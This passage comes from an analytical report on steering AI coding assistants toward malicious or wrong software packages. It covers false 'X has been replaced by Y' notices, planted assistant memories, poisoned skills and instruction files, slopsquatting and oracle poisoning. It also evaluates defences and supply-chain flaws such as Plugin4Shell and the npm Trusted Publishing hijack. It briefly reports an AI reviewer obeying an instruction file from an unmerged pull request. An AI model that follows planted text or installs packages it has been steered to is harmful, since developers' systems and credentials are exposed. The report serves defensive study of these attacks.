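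If language models had the same separation, a model would ignore "install Y" in a retrieved page. It would still take in "X has been replaced by Y", because the tool retrieved the page so that the model could learn facts from it. Even a perfect defence against planted commands would therefore not stop this attack.

Safety training is unlikely to help much either, because whether a library has a new name is a neutral factual question. Ye and colleagues argue that outside text can override a model's own knowledge fairly easily on such questions, and that safety training can't and shouldn't fully control how models answer them.

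The evidence that filters miss bare replacement notices is indirect. The prompt-injection filters that Przymus and colleagues tried missed most of the team's false bug reports. Microsoft suggests finding memory attacks by searching for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". This search suits the prompts Microsoft found, which all included a command to remember something, but a replacement notice needs none of those words. None of this work tested a bare replacement notice, so the miss rate is unknown.

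A filter could instead flag any text that recommends changing packages. It would catch the false sentence, but it would also catch every genuine migration guide, which developers need when they ask how to replace an old library.

The distinction between statements and commands matters less in an instruction file, because an agent treats the whole file as guidance. Writing "X has been replaced by Y" there has much the same effect as an order to use Y.

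### Why the wording can't settle the matter

Real packages do get replaced. The Python library PyPDF2, which handles PDF files, continued under the name pypdf. Gymnasium, which a different organisation maintains, replaced Gym, a toolkit for training AI agents. A model that didn't take replacement notices into account would keep recommending abandoned software, so relying on them is usually the right policy. But an attacker can copy the wording of a real notice and change only the names.

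Bayes' rule shows what a model can learn from the text $s$ of a notice:

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{true}\mid s]}{\Pr[\text{false}\mid s]}=\frac{\Pr[s\mid \text{true}]}{\Pr[s\mid \text{false}]}\times\frac{\Pr[\text{true}]}{\Pr[\text{false}]}$$

If false notices use the same wording as true ones, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the model's odds stay the same however carefully it reads. A more capable model may notice clumsy forgeries, or remember that X was under active development when its training ended, but it can't know from memory what happened to X last month.

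The model, or the tool around it, can check sources outside the text. X's maintainers control its registry page and official repository, where a genuine name change usually appears. Provenance, a verifiable record of where something came from, can show who published a notice or package.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this helps. Suppose that 9,500 of 10,000 replacement notices are true and 500 are false, and that X's own registry page confirms 90% of the true ones. It also confirms 1% of the false ones, because attackers sometimes take over a maintainer's account.

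| | True notices | False notices |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by X's page | 8,550 | 5 |
| Not confirmed | 950 | 495 |

An agent that acted only on confirmed notices would avoid 495 of the 500 false ones but also reject 950 true ones. Roughly two-thirds of the unconfirmed notices would be true, so a missing confirmation is a reason to ask a person and doesn't prove an attack.

Confirmations are missing mostly because maintainers stop updating their packages. PyCrypto, a Python encryption library, had its last release in 2013, before its best-known replacement, PyCryptodome, existed. Its registry page therefore could not name the replacement.

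The confirmation also has to come from X's maintainers, because the attacker controls Y's page, README and website. A provenance record for Y can prove that someone built it from a particular repository, but not whether X's maintainers approve of it. Repository links can also mislead, since a malicious package can list a famous project's address as its own.

Even a confirmed notice doesn't guarantee safety. The attackers who deceived the maintainers of debug, chalk and axios published under the packages' real names, and could have used the same access to post a replacement notice. A maintainer can also hand a project over to someone who later turns out to be malicious.

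### Where promotion ends and attack begins

The claim "X has been replaced by Y" may come from a criminal or from someone marketing Y, and the text alone often doesn't show which.

| Case | Is the text true? | Can the user easily see it? | Does the product harm the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation written to help agents find the c15t library | Apparently | Yes | No sign of it |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons that plant a memory | Often a matter of opinion | No, unless they inspect the link or the stored memory | No sign of it |
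| READMEs of the PromptMink bait packages | Mostly | Yes | Yes, through a dependency |
| A legitimate company's false claim that a rival library is discontinued (hypothetical) | No | Yes | Not directly |

Microsoft counts the buttons as poisoning even though real businesses were behind all of them. It compares them to search engine poisoning, which manipulates rankings, and to adware, which stays on a user's device and keeps promoting brands without informed consent. Some of the prompts not only asked for trust but also put complete marketing copy into the assistant's memory. The makers of one tool for building such buttons market it as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

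The button offers only a summary, and someone who wants a summary has little reason to read a long web address. A company could respond that the user clicked the button and that the request is visible in the assistant's input box and when the user hovers over the link, but this is a weak defense.

Consent is a reasonable test for the buttons, but it would miss the PromptMink packages because their READMEs were public. A test based on harm would catch PromptMink but miss the buttons. The wrongs differ because the buttons corrupt the advice itself, while PromptMink used advice that looked sound to get malicious code onto a computer. A team that finds a planted memory can delete it, but a team that finds PromptMink must assume that attackers have its passwords and keys.

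The result of the harm test can also change over time, because an attacker can add malicious code to a useful package after assistants have begun to recommend it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by a US non-profit research organisation, calls this a rug pull. The promotional text may never change, so inspecting it would not show when promotion became an attack.

### How the official and community taxonomies classify the cases

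Three widely used taxonomies cover parts of this attack. Vassilev and colleagues, whose taxonomy NIST published in March 2025, classify attacks by the attacker's goals and capabilities. MITRE lists individual techniques, and its July 2026 release added several involving poisoned agent tools. OWASP (2026), in its August 3 edition, ranks ten risks to applications that use language models.

OWASP has a separate list for agents, first published in December 2025. According to Invicti, the language-model list applies when a model is a component of an application, and the agent list applies when the model acts, with tools and a memory. A poisoned memory or skill fits most naturally under the entries for memory and context poisoning and for the agentic supply chain in the agent list's first edition.

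The next table gives the closest taxonomy entry for each case. Some matches are judgements, because the taxonomies don't cover a false replacement notice.

| Case | NIST taxonomy | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP language-model list |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence in training data | Data poisoning | Poison Training Data | Data and Model Poisoning |
| False sentence in a retrieved document | Indirect prompt injection | RAG Poisoning, or AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Prompt Injection, or Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
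| False sentence in an instruction file | Indirect prompt injection | AI Agent Tool Poisoning for a skill, Modify AI Agent Configuration for a settings file | Prompt Injection, or Supply Chain |
| Planted memory | Indirect prompt injection | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Prompt Injection |
| Slopsquatting | No entry in its index | Discover LLM Hallucinations, Publish Hallucinated Entities | Misinformation |

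The taxonomies largely agree about training data and differ most over retrieved documents. Vassilev and colleagues use the same name for planted commands and planted falsehoods that arrive through a document. MITRE separates them more clearly. Its entry on RAG poisoning covers false or misleading information and lists prompt injection as a further possibility. MITRE also distinguishes a poisoned tool from an uncompromised tool that returns poisoned data, and the Context Hub test was an example of the second. OWASP's definition of prompt injection, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, is broad enough to include a false statement, because it covers any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend.

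Slopsquatting shows the differences best. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws such as inaccuracy that cause failures without an adversary. An invented package name starts as such an error, which the attacker then exploits without tampering with the model. MITRE has separate entries for searching for invented names and registering them. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, from the previous edition, uses the attack as an example of what can happen when a model gives false information.

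None of these entries specifically covers steering which dependency a developer gets. MITRE has an entry on compromised packages, but it concerns software commonly used to build or run AI systems. A malicious date library that an assistant adds to an ordinary shopping site fits that entry poorly. A vulnerable version of a real library fits even worse, since nobody has published anything malicious. Insecure code is covered more clearly, because Vassilev and colleagues name insecure code suggestions as a possible result of data poisoning.

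ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels: "feasible" for techniques that worked in research, "demonstrated" for those that worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" for those that a threat actor used in a real incident. The July 2026 release rates both slopsquatting entries as demonstrated, which fits the thin evidence that criminals get package names from models. It gives planted memories the same rating, although Microsoft found real companies trying to plant them. That rating can be correct if a company promoting itself doesn't count as a threat actor, so it too depends on where the line is drawn between promotion and attack. The release also rates poisoned tool instructions as demonstrated, which already looks too low after the Paperclip campaign.

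Rankings and incident counts don't show how common poisoned package recommendations are. OWASP based three-quarters of its 2026 list on a vote by practitioners and the rest on 7,714 recorded incidents. According to Invicti, prompt injection came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone, while misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incidents. OWASP attributes prompt injection's low rank in the incident data to working defences. The source of the data may also matter, because the incidents came from public vulnerability databases, which are unlikely to list a false sentence in a manual. Installing the same malicious package could also count as prompt injection, a supply chain failure or misinformation, depending on how the assistant came to recommend it.

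## Controls on what the model reads and how it chooses

A team can block an attack without classifying it, but each control works only on attacks that pass through the point it guards. Some controls check what goes into the model or what it reads during a task, and others limit which package names it can write.

| Control | What it checks | Entry points it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data screening | Whether a file looks planted | Training data |
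| Documentation from specifications or verified owners | Who supplied a page | Retrieved documents |
| Review, signing and pinning | Whether an instruction file is the version someone approved | Instruction files |
| Filtering and voting | Whether a page looks suspicious, or other pages agree with it | Retrieved documents |
| Limits on an agent's permissions | Which actions outside text can lead to | Documents, project files, inputs of security tools |
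| Live registry and vulnerability data | Whether a package exists, or a version has known flaws | Model error, partly training data |
| Adaptive unlearning | Whether the names a model tends to write exist | Model error |
| Restricted generation | Whether a name is on a list | All of them, for the outputs it covers |

### Screening training data

A screen doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, because a backdoor needs a minimum number of examples. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. If a screen removes a share $c$ of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to survive must plant:

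$$n=\frac{250}{1-c}$$

A screen that catches 90% of poisoned documents raises the number an attacker must plant from 250 to 2,500. This assumes that the screen is equally likely to catch each document. An attacker who finds wording that passes can reuse it, and the catch rate $c$ is then close to zero for those documents.

The main drawback is lost data. A screen that wrongly flags 1% of clean files would remove a million files from a collection of 100 million. Popular libraries would hardly be affected, but an obscure one could lose some of its few genuine examples and become easier to target.

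A developer can also test a suspicious batch by training a small model on it, mixed with clean examples of the same task. Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean examples can bring out a hidden backdoor. Nobody appears to have measured what share of planted package recommendations any of these checks would catch.

### Documentation with a known origin

Context Hub, the documentation service that Shmueli tested with poisoned guides, let contributors label their own guides "official". Shmueli proposes replacing the label with cryptographic proof that the contributor controls the company's web domain. The alternative is to compile guides from official specifications, as Shmueli's own product does.

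Either approach should keep a stranger's guide from passing as the company's own, but Shmueli measured only the attack, not these defences. Both also exclude useful text. A specification lists a service's operations and their parameters but rarely explains which library should replace an abandoned one, and many small packages have no specification. Requiring proof of ownership would exclude volunteers, who wrote much of what made Context Hub useful.

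Proof of ownership identifies who published a page, but the page may still be wrong. The companies whose llms.txt files named unregistered packages would have passed the check because the files were on their own domains.

### Review, signing and pinning

Instruction files are usually short enough for a person to read, and a project can require approval for every change. A tool should also load only the approved copy. That rule would have stopped the attack in which an AI reviewer followed a CLAUDE.md file in an unmerged pull request.

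The model sometimes rejects a bad file itself. Pillar Security describes an attacker who replaced a project's AI configuration file with hostile instructions. Claude Code refused them within 82 seconds. That is one case, and a line recommending one library over another is much less conspicuous. Most of the skill scanners that Liu, Hsu and colleagues tried missed such lines.

A digital signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the advice in it is sound. The attacker who copied Paperclip's skills could have signed the copies under their own organisation's name.

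A pin ties an installation to one reviewed version, so that a later change doesn't reach the user unnoticed. Red Hat (2026) describes Claude Code plug-ins whose updates had neither a pinned version nor a content hash, so anyone who reran the installation got whatever was then in the repository's default branch. The plug-ins also ran with the user's full permissions. One skill could start a command that called a script, although the user had agreed only to the original installation.

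Pinning blocks repairs as well as attacks. A pinned skill that lists a vulnerable dependency will keep listing it until someone reviews and adopts a newer version.

### Plugin4Shell

A pin protects the user only if the tool checks that it received the pinned version. On September 17, 2026, the security company AIR disclosed in *Plugin4Shell* that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version of a plugin but never verified that they had received it.

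Marketplaces pin a plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one exact snapshot of its code. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), a news article about the disclosure, explains that the version-control program Git also allows a branch to have a name that looks like a hash. A branch is a movable label that the repository's owner can point at any code. If a branch and a snapshot share a name, Git uses the branch. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make the agent install unreviewed code, and the agent would report a clean installation of the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a slightly different flaw with the same result.

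The agents had used the hash only as an address. The repair also uses it as a check, so that the agent installs the code only if:

$$\mathrm{hash}(\text{code received})=\mathrm{hash}(\text{code reviewed})$$

Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code with version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex with version 0.146.0. As of September 21, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. AIR argues that marketplaces can't solve the problem on their own because the agent determines what the pin refers to. A marketplace could accept only plugins from hosts that forbid such branch names, in effect only GitHub, but this would not stop the Gemini CLI variant.

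The attack requires control of the plugin's repository and nothing from the victim beyond having the plugin installed. AIR's earlier research suggests that gaining this control is realistic. It reports that 925 skills in use, affecting 134,000 agents, changed hands through takeovers of their repositories. AIR, which sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, says its customers were unaffected.

In November 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets administrators restrict Copilot's skills, agents, hooks and outside tools to those that come in plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. This gives a company one channel to review instead of several, but it also makes that channel more valuable to an attacker, so the company depends more on its pins being enforced.

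### Filtering retrieved documents and limiting their influence

Shmueli suggests that documentation services scan submissions for executable instructions and references to unverified packages. If "unverified" means absent from the registry, the scan would have caught both of Shmueli's poisoned guides, because nobody had registered the packages they named. A real attacker would register the package first, which would defeat this check. A stricter filter could also flag packages that are new or have few users, but it would flag many legitimate ones too.

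A search tool can instead limit the influence of any one document. The model answers the request separately from each retrieved document, and the tool picks the package that most of the answers name. With $k$ documents, an attacker must control more than $k/2$ of them to guarantee that the tool picks the attacker's package.

Ye and colleagues' retrieval counts roughly indicate how well a vote would work. In their Python comparison, copied manual pages with one plain comment filled an average of 2.4 of the ten places, so a vote would probably have defeated most of those attacks. ImportSnare's optimised pages filled an average of 6.0 places, and a vote could have helped the attacker. The tool could allow one vote per publisher instead of one per page, which would force the attacker to control several sites or accounts.

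Voting on ten documents takes ten model calls instead of one, and it misses answers that depend on combining two pages. It also favours old information. If a library changes its name, nine older pages with the old name would outvote the first page with the new one. Voting can't help in a service like Context Hub, which keeps only one guide per library.

### Separating outside text from the power to act

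Developers can split an agent into two parts. The first reads outside text but cannot run commands or edit files. It returns a short answer in a fixed format to the second, which can do both but never receives the original text. If a poisoned manual contains an instruction to delete files or add a rule to CLAUDE.md, the instruction reaches only the first part, which cannot carry it out.

A false statement about a package still gets through, because it contains no command that could be blocked. If a page falsely states that Y has replaced library X, the reading part enters Y in the package name field, and the second part installs Y.

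Most of the exploitable GitHub workflows that Wang, Hou and colleagues found have the same gap, since a later script trusts the model's answer.

To close the gap, the tool has to track where a value came from. It would mark Y as coming from an outside page, and the install step would refuse Y until X's registry page or a person confirmed the replacement. This takes people's time, since in the earlier example someone would have had to look into 1,445 of the 10,000 replacement notices.

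### Giving the model current data

Live vulnerability data gives the model information about recent releases that it otherwise lacks. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' test, giving the model a list of safer versions reduced vulnerable choices far more than telling it to be careful. The data doesn't include unreported flaws and usually doesn't include new malicious packages. A false advisory would mislead the model because it would appear to come from a trusted database. Each lookup also takes time and needs a connection to the source.

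Registry data can similarly help with invented names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compared several defences on eight small open models. In one, the tool retrieved five registry entries relevant to the request and gave them to the model. In another, the model criticised and revised its own answer up to five times. The researchers also ran prompts that told the model to install a nonexistent package. The table shows the percentage of named packages that were invented, using the published rates averaged over the eight models.

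| Language | Ordinary prompts: no defence | Registry entries | Self-check | Hostile prompts: no defence | Registry entries | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22 | 11 | 19 | 73 | 38 | 53 |
| JavaScript | 23 | 36 | 18 | 76 | 58 | 57 |
| Ruby | 35 | 12 | 32 | 86 | 78 | 75 |
| Rust | 38 | 13 | 33 | 57 | 63 | 54 |

On ordinary prompts, the registry-entry defence cut the rate by half or more in three languages but raised it in JavaScript, for seven of the eight models. The researchers suspect that the npm index, or the way they searched it, caused the increase.

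The rates on hostile prompts show how strongly a package name in the prompt influences the model to use it. They don't show how the models would treat a false name in a manual, because the user in these prompts directly requested the false package. Methods that only changed how the model chose its next word, without consulting a registry, gave little reliable protection. One of them, DoLa, raised the average rate on ordinary prompts from 29.7% to 38.0%.

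### Adaptive unlearning

Supplying registry entries does not change the model's tendency to invent package names. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) introduces adaptive unlearning, which trains a finished model to stop inventing them.

The model first writes code for a set of programming requests and then lists the packages that the code needs. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of the PyPI index. The index serves as the judge: a name that it contains counts as valid, and any other name counts as invented. The training then combines three terms:

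$$\mathcal{L}=1.00\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{valid}}+1.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{invented}}+1.00\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}$$

Minimising $\mathcal{L}$ makes the valid names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while its last term keeps the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before. Once a request stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the process repeats, because a model trained on fixed wording could learn to avoid mistakes only for those exact requests.

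The researchers tried this on two DeepSeek-Coder models and compared it with gradient ascent, a simpler method that only trains the model away from its invented names. The coding score is the average over four sets of programming tests.

| Method | 7B model: invented names (%) | Coding score (%) | 16B model: invented names (%) | Coding score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.23 | 66.98 | 27.75 | 77.40 |
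| Gradient ascent | 7.20 | 66.95 | 13.75 | 77.35 |
| Adaptive unlearning | 2.56 | 68.57 | 6.13 | 73.17 |

Adaptive unlearning removed 88% of the invented names from the smaller model without reducing its coding ability. On the larger model, it removed 78% but lowered the coding score by 4.2 points. Gradient ascent removed half of the larger model's invented names and left its coding score almost unchanged.

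The 40 "unseen prompts" used for testing were only rewordings of the 20 training requests, which the researchers had chosen because they produced many invented names. The results show that the training carries over to new wording, but they don't show whether it carries over to new tasks. Both models are small, all the requests were for Python, and the team couldn't afford to train a model as large as those leading companies offer.

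The method's main advantage is that it needs no registry lookup after training. It would probably do little against a poisoned skill, because models that rarely invent names can still be easy to steer.

### When the attacker registers the name first

The judge checks only whether a name exists. If an attacker registers an invented name before someone saves the copy of PyPI, the name counts as valid, and training makes the model recommend the malicious package more often. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues call this oracle poisoning. The training process doesn't reveal it, because a hostile registration looks the same as an honest one.

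In one of the paper's examples, the probabilities of two real package names rose from almost zero to nearly one during training. The probability of a mislabeled malicious name could presumably rise in the same way.

Churilov estimates this risk from the number of new registrations. A PyPI or npm list saved at the end of the six months would have mislabelled about 1.1% of the invented names as valid. The share is small, but an attacker needs only one name and would choose one that models often repeat. A list saved before a registry removed a malicious package would also have counted that package's name as valid.

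Even a protective registration makes existence checks less reliable. Eriksen's placeholder for react-codeshift keeps attackers from using that name, but a tool that checks only whether a package exists now treats the placeholder as a real package.

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues recommend an audited copy of the registry. An auditor could leave out placeholders, known malware and packages with little history. Using an old copy would take less work and would exclude recent attacks, but it would also label every newer legitimate package as invented, and training on those labels would teach the model to avoid these packages. Tools that retrieve registry entries, or restrict the model to registered names, have the same weakness.

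### Restricting the answer to approved packages

A tool can also prevent the model from writing a name that isn't on a list. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, did this for the command "pip install". A model writes a name in pieces and gives each possible next piece a probability. Let $A$ be the list of allowed names, $u$ the part of the name written so far and $v$ a possible next piece. PackMonitor changes the probabilities to:

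$$p'(v\mid u)=\begin{cases}p(v\mid u)/Z & \text{if a name in } A \text{ begins with } uv\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$Z$ makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. The model can end the name only after writing a complete name from the list.

The researchers restricted the package names a model could write to a list of 706,618 PyPI names. Without the restriction, five open models invented between 3.25% and 8.39% of the packages they named. With it they invented none, which the design guarantees if the list is correct. Answers took 1.07 to 1.28 times as long with the restriction, and 1.10 to 1.70 times as long when the models were given registry entries instead. Scores on a standard coding test didn't change, because the restriction applies only after an install command. By contrast, earlier fine-tuning on data without invented names had cut one model's score from 72.6% to 45.7%.

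Restricting a model to real package names doesn't ensure that it recommends a suitable package. Suppose the model has written "requests-" and would continue with an invented ending 70% of the time, "oauthlib" 20% of the time and "toolbelt" 10% of the time. If only the two real endings are allowed, their probabilities rise to 67% and 33%, even if neither package does the job. The researchers checked whether the names existed, not whether the packages suited the task. For one model, CodeLlama, the number of recommended packages rose from 1,004 to 1,514, which may mean that it added packages nobody needed.

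Liu, Liu and colleagues tested only install commands in chat answers. The restriction doesn't yet cover manifests, build files or coding agents. It wouldn't have changed ImportSnare's success rates either, because Ye and colleagues counted only import statements. The tool must also be able to alter the model's probabilities, which anyone running an open model can do but customers of a commercial one generally can't.

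A list of everything on PyPI includes any malicious package that the registry hasn't removed, so an organisation can instead limit the model to its own list of approved packages. This blocks any malicious name that nobody has approved, whether it came from training data, a manual or a skill, which no other control in this group does. However, someone has to assess each package that developers want to add, and a list of names doesn't prevent vulnerable versions or insecure code. The model must also be able to answer that no approved package fits, or the restriction will make it choose one anyway.

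## Controls between the recommendation and the installed package

Customers of a commercial model usually can't restrict which package names it outputs, but they can screen the packages it recommends before installation. Controls at this stage work the same way whether a bad recommendation came from a model error or an attacker's manipulation.

### Why checking that a package exists fails

The common advice to look up an AI-suggested package in the registry before installing it fails once an attacker has registered the name. Finding the package there may even reassure the developer.

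The name may also belong to a real package that does something else. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence*, looked up four names that models had mistakenly given for well-known Python libraries and found a PyPI package under each. The "tabula" package formats text tables and was last released in 2012, while someone who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs tabula-py. The "haystack" package searches a program's memory, while the framework for building language-model applications is haystack-ai.

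The four names came from a paper by Akash Raj and Sargam Sahu, who built a detector for invented package names. According to Schipper, half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI. A registry lookup missed all of these, but a classifier that used each package's name and metadata caught them. The figure covers only flagged names, so it doesn't show how many bad names got past both checks.

A lookup can also reject valid names. Programs that use the web framework Ember import modules that have no registry entry of their own, so a lookup wrongly marks them as invented. Schipper also checked 34 package names from install commands his own agents proposed in August 2026. Only one was missing from the registries, and it was a tool he had written and never published. An early version of his script also mistook three ordinary words in the agents' text for package names, and all three were registered.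 This is one developer's small sample, but PyPI alone has more than 700,000 names, so the existence of a name is weak evidence that it is the right one.

### Approved lists and private registries

An organisation can keep a list of assessed packages and enforce it with a private registry, a server that holds copies of the approved packages. Developers and agents install from this server rather than from npm or PyPI, so if a model recommends a package that isn't on the list, the installation fails. Restricting the model's output has a similar effect, but a private registry works with any model and applies to manifests as well as install commands.

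The private registry has to be the only source. If the package manager falls back to the public registry when a name is missing, an unapproved malicious package installs normally. A dependency can also come straight from a Git repository or a web address. According to GitHub, npm has refused both since version 12 unless the user allows them. Kochan, the lead maintainer of pnpm, an alternative JavaScript package manager, announced in *pnpm 11.0* that it now blocks such sources for the dependencies of dependencies. GitHub explained in *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) that Git dependencies were a particular problem because they could include a configuration file that let an attacker run code during installation even with install scripts turned off.

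The private registry should hold specific releases, not just approved names, and drop those with known flaws.

The main drawback of the list is the work of assessing packages for it. Bloom Security, a company cited by Zorz (2026) in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine. For a company with 100 developers, that would be about 35,000 installations a month. Most are presumably repeats, but if even 1% involved a package that wasn't on the list, someone would have 350 to assess. Each package also brings its own dependencies. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the average npm package relies on 79 others.

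### Cooldowns

A cooldown refuses releases younger than a set age. It doesn't detect malware, but gives other people time to find it and the registry time to remove it. If $d$ is the length of the cooldown and $T$ the time between a malicious release's publication and its removal, then for someone who would otherwise install it at once:

$$\Pr[\text{stopped}]=\Pr[T\le d]$$

For attacks on popular packages, $T$ is usually short. Kochan wrote in *pnpm 10.16* that registries remove most such releases within an hour. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructed 41 malicious releases and found that a strict one-day cooldown alone would have kept out 36 of them (88%). Researchers can reconstruct only discovered attacks, so this figure is probably too high for attacks overall.

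$T$ can be much longer for an obscure package. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. A seven-day cooldown does not block a malicious release that has been on the registry for months.

Attackers can also wait out a cooldown, an objection that Socket reports from critics who call cooldowns "security theater". An attacker can publish a malicious package a week before planting the poisoned manual page. But the package then has to go undetected through a week of automated scanning before it reaches its first victim. If the attacker starts with a harmless package, adding malware requires a new release, which starts a new waiting period. Adding a harmful file to an old release might avoid the wait, but PyPI blocks new files on releases older than fourteen days, according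 to the blogger Stéphane Robert.

If everybody waited, fewer people would run into an attack early and report it. The loss may be small, though. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) pointed out that people who benefit from a cooldown weren't reviewing updates anyway.

pnpm has applied a one-day cooldown by default since April 2026, while npm has offered one since February but leaves it off, as Robert notes. Kochan wrote that pnpm 11 would not select newly published packages until they were a day old. The release notes reproduced in NewReleases' *npm pnpm 11.1.3* describe a looser rule. If pnpm selects a release that is too new, the default setting adds it to the project's list of exceptions and continues with the installation.

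This presumably happens when no older release fits the request, which is always the case for a package registered an hour ago. The default would then protect a project from a hijacked update to a library it already uses, but not from a newly registered slopsquatting package. A team that wants to stop both has to turn on the strict setting. That kind of cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases.

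Since July 2025, GitHub's update bot Dependabot has had a cooldown option, which delays updates to new releases. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined 1,462 popular repositories that used the bot and found that 135 (9%) had adopted cooldowns by the end of April 2026. Most set a seven-day delay. In many cases, a warning from a security tool had prompted the change. One repository had misspelled the setting's name, so its cooldown delayed nothing. The study did not measure how many attacks the cooldowns stopped.

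Cooldowns also delay security fixes. When a developer asks pnpm to fix known vulnerabilities, it exempts the lowest patched version in each advisory from the delay, according to Kochan. npm 12 warns the developer if the cooldown blocks a fix, according to its changelog. Because of pnpm's exemption, a false advisory that named a malicious release as the patched version could get that release past the cooldown.

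A smaller problem is that bots may propose updates that the package manager then refuses. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes tests that failed because of updates to caniuse-lite, which has a new release almost every day. Developers who get tired of such failures may exempt more packages than they should.

### Vulnerability databases and malware scanners

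Checking a version against a vulnerability database works best for old releases with published flaws, which a cooldown misses. But many flaws take years to get into the database. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first npm release with a flaw and the flaw's publication in OSV or the US National Vulnerability Database.

That delay matters less for poisoned recommendations than for software security in general. An attacker who steers victims to an old release needs a flaw to exploit, and the easiest flaws to exploit are those already published and explained, which the check catches. The check would miss an unpublished flaw, but an attacker who had found one may have little need to influence which version the victim installs.

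Advisory databases are less reliable for malicious packages. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that some of the eight packages in the campaign that began in 2023 had no advisories. A scanner that relied on advisories would have treated those packages as clean.

A malware scanner examines a package's code or behaviour, so it can catch a package that nobody has reported. npm runs such scans itself. It also offers staged publishing, in which a maintainer uploads a release and a person approves it separately. Since September 2026, the approval has had to wait until the scan is complete, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in the same month the security company Aikido found an already documented version of the Shai-Hulud worm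 in four new npm releases that had got past npm's scanning. Known malware can therefore get through, though four releases don't establish how often it does.

### Lockfiles and checksums

A lockfile protects a project from later changes to a dependency it has already accepted. If an attacker hijacks a library and publishes a malicious update, a build server that installs strictly from the lockfile stays on the old release. If someone alters the old release's files, the checksum no longer matches and the installation fails. In pnpm 11, "pnpm ci" deletes the installed packages and reinstalls exactly what the lockfile specifies.

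A lockfile doesn't help when a package is first accepted, and it keeps a vulnerable version in place until someone updates the entry. An agent can also write a bad entry into the lockfile, or a stranger can propose one in a pull request. According to NewReleases, pnpm now checks existing lockfile entries against the project's cooldown and provenance rules and stops the installation if an entry breaks them.

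### Provenance and the npm Trusted Publishing flaw

A provenance attestation is a signed record of the repository and automated workflow that produced a package. On npm, it usually comes with Trusted Publishing, which became generally available in July 2025. Maintainers used to publish with a long-lived, password-like token that a thief could reuse. With Trusted Publishing, the maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow may publish the package, and each run of the workflow gets a credential that expires within minutes.

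Few teams could insist on provenance for every dependency. Commit's *Half of npm’s Top Packages Don’t Use Trusted Publishing* checked 27 of the most-downloaded npm packages and found that about half didn't use trusted publishing. pnpm offers a milder, opt-in rule that refuses a release if the evidence of how it was published is weaker than for an earlier release. This helps when a thief publishes from a stolen account and skips the project's usual workflow. However, as *A Difference Without a Distinction* points out, a change in how a project publishes doesn't prove that the release was unauthorised.

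A flaw that became public in October 2026 could let an attacker get valid provenance for someone else's package. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) quotes Golan Myers of Bloom Security comparing the problem to a lock that checks the address on the door but not who owns the house.

npm identified the trusted repository by its name, which consists of the owner and the project. GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number and included it in the publishing token, but npm ignored the number until the first successful release from that repository. Suppose a maintainer set up Trusted Publishing, never used it, and later renamed or deleted the repository. The old name was then free in many cases. An attacker could create a repository under that name with a workflow file of the expected name, and npm would let it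 publish new versions of the maintainer's package.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. Its researchers carried out the whole attack on a package of their own. Zorz reports that a release published this way carried a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository. A person checking that repository's address against the one the maintainer had approved might have noticed nothing, because the addresses were the same. pnpm's rule probably wouldn't have helped either, since the hijacked release would have had evidence at least as strong as that of earlier releases.

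Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub announced a fix on October 2. A new Trusted Publishing set-up now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it, and the first release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. It is unclear from GitHub's statement whether the change also covers set-ups that had already been used to publish. Nobody knows whether criminals used the flaw. According to Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, Bloom blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the exposed packages. That package was open to hijacking but had not necessarily been hijacked.

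GitHub also stopped npm from accepting publishing tokens from workflows started by issue comments at the same time, The Hacker News reports. This closes one direct route by which an outsider's text could lead to a release.

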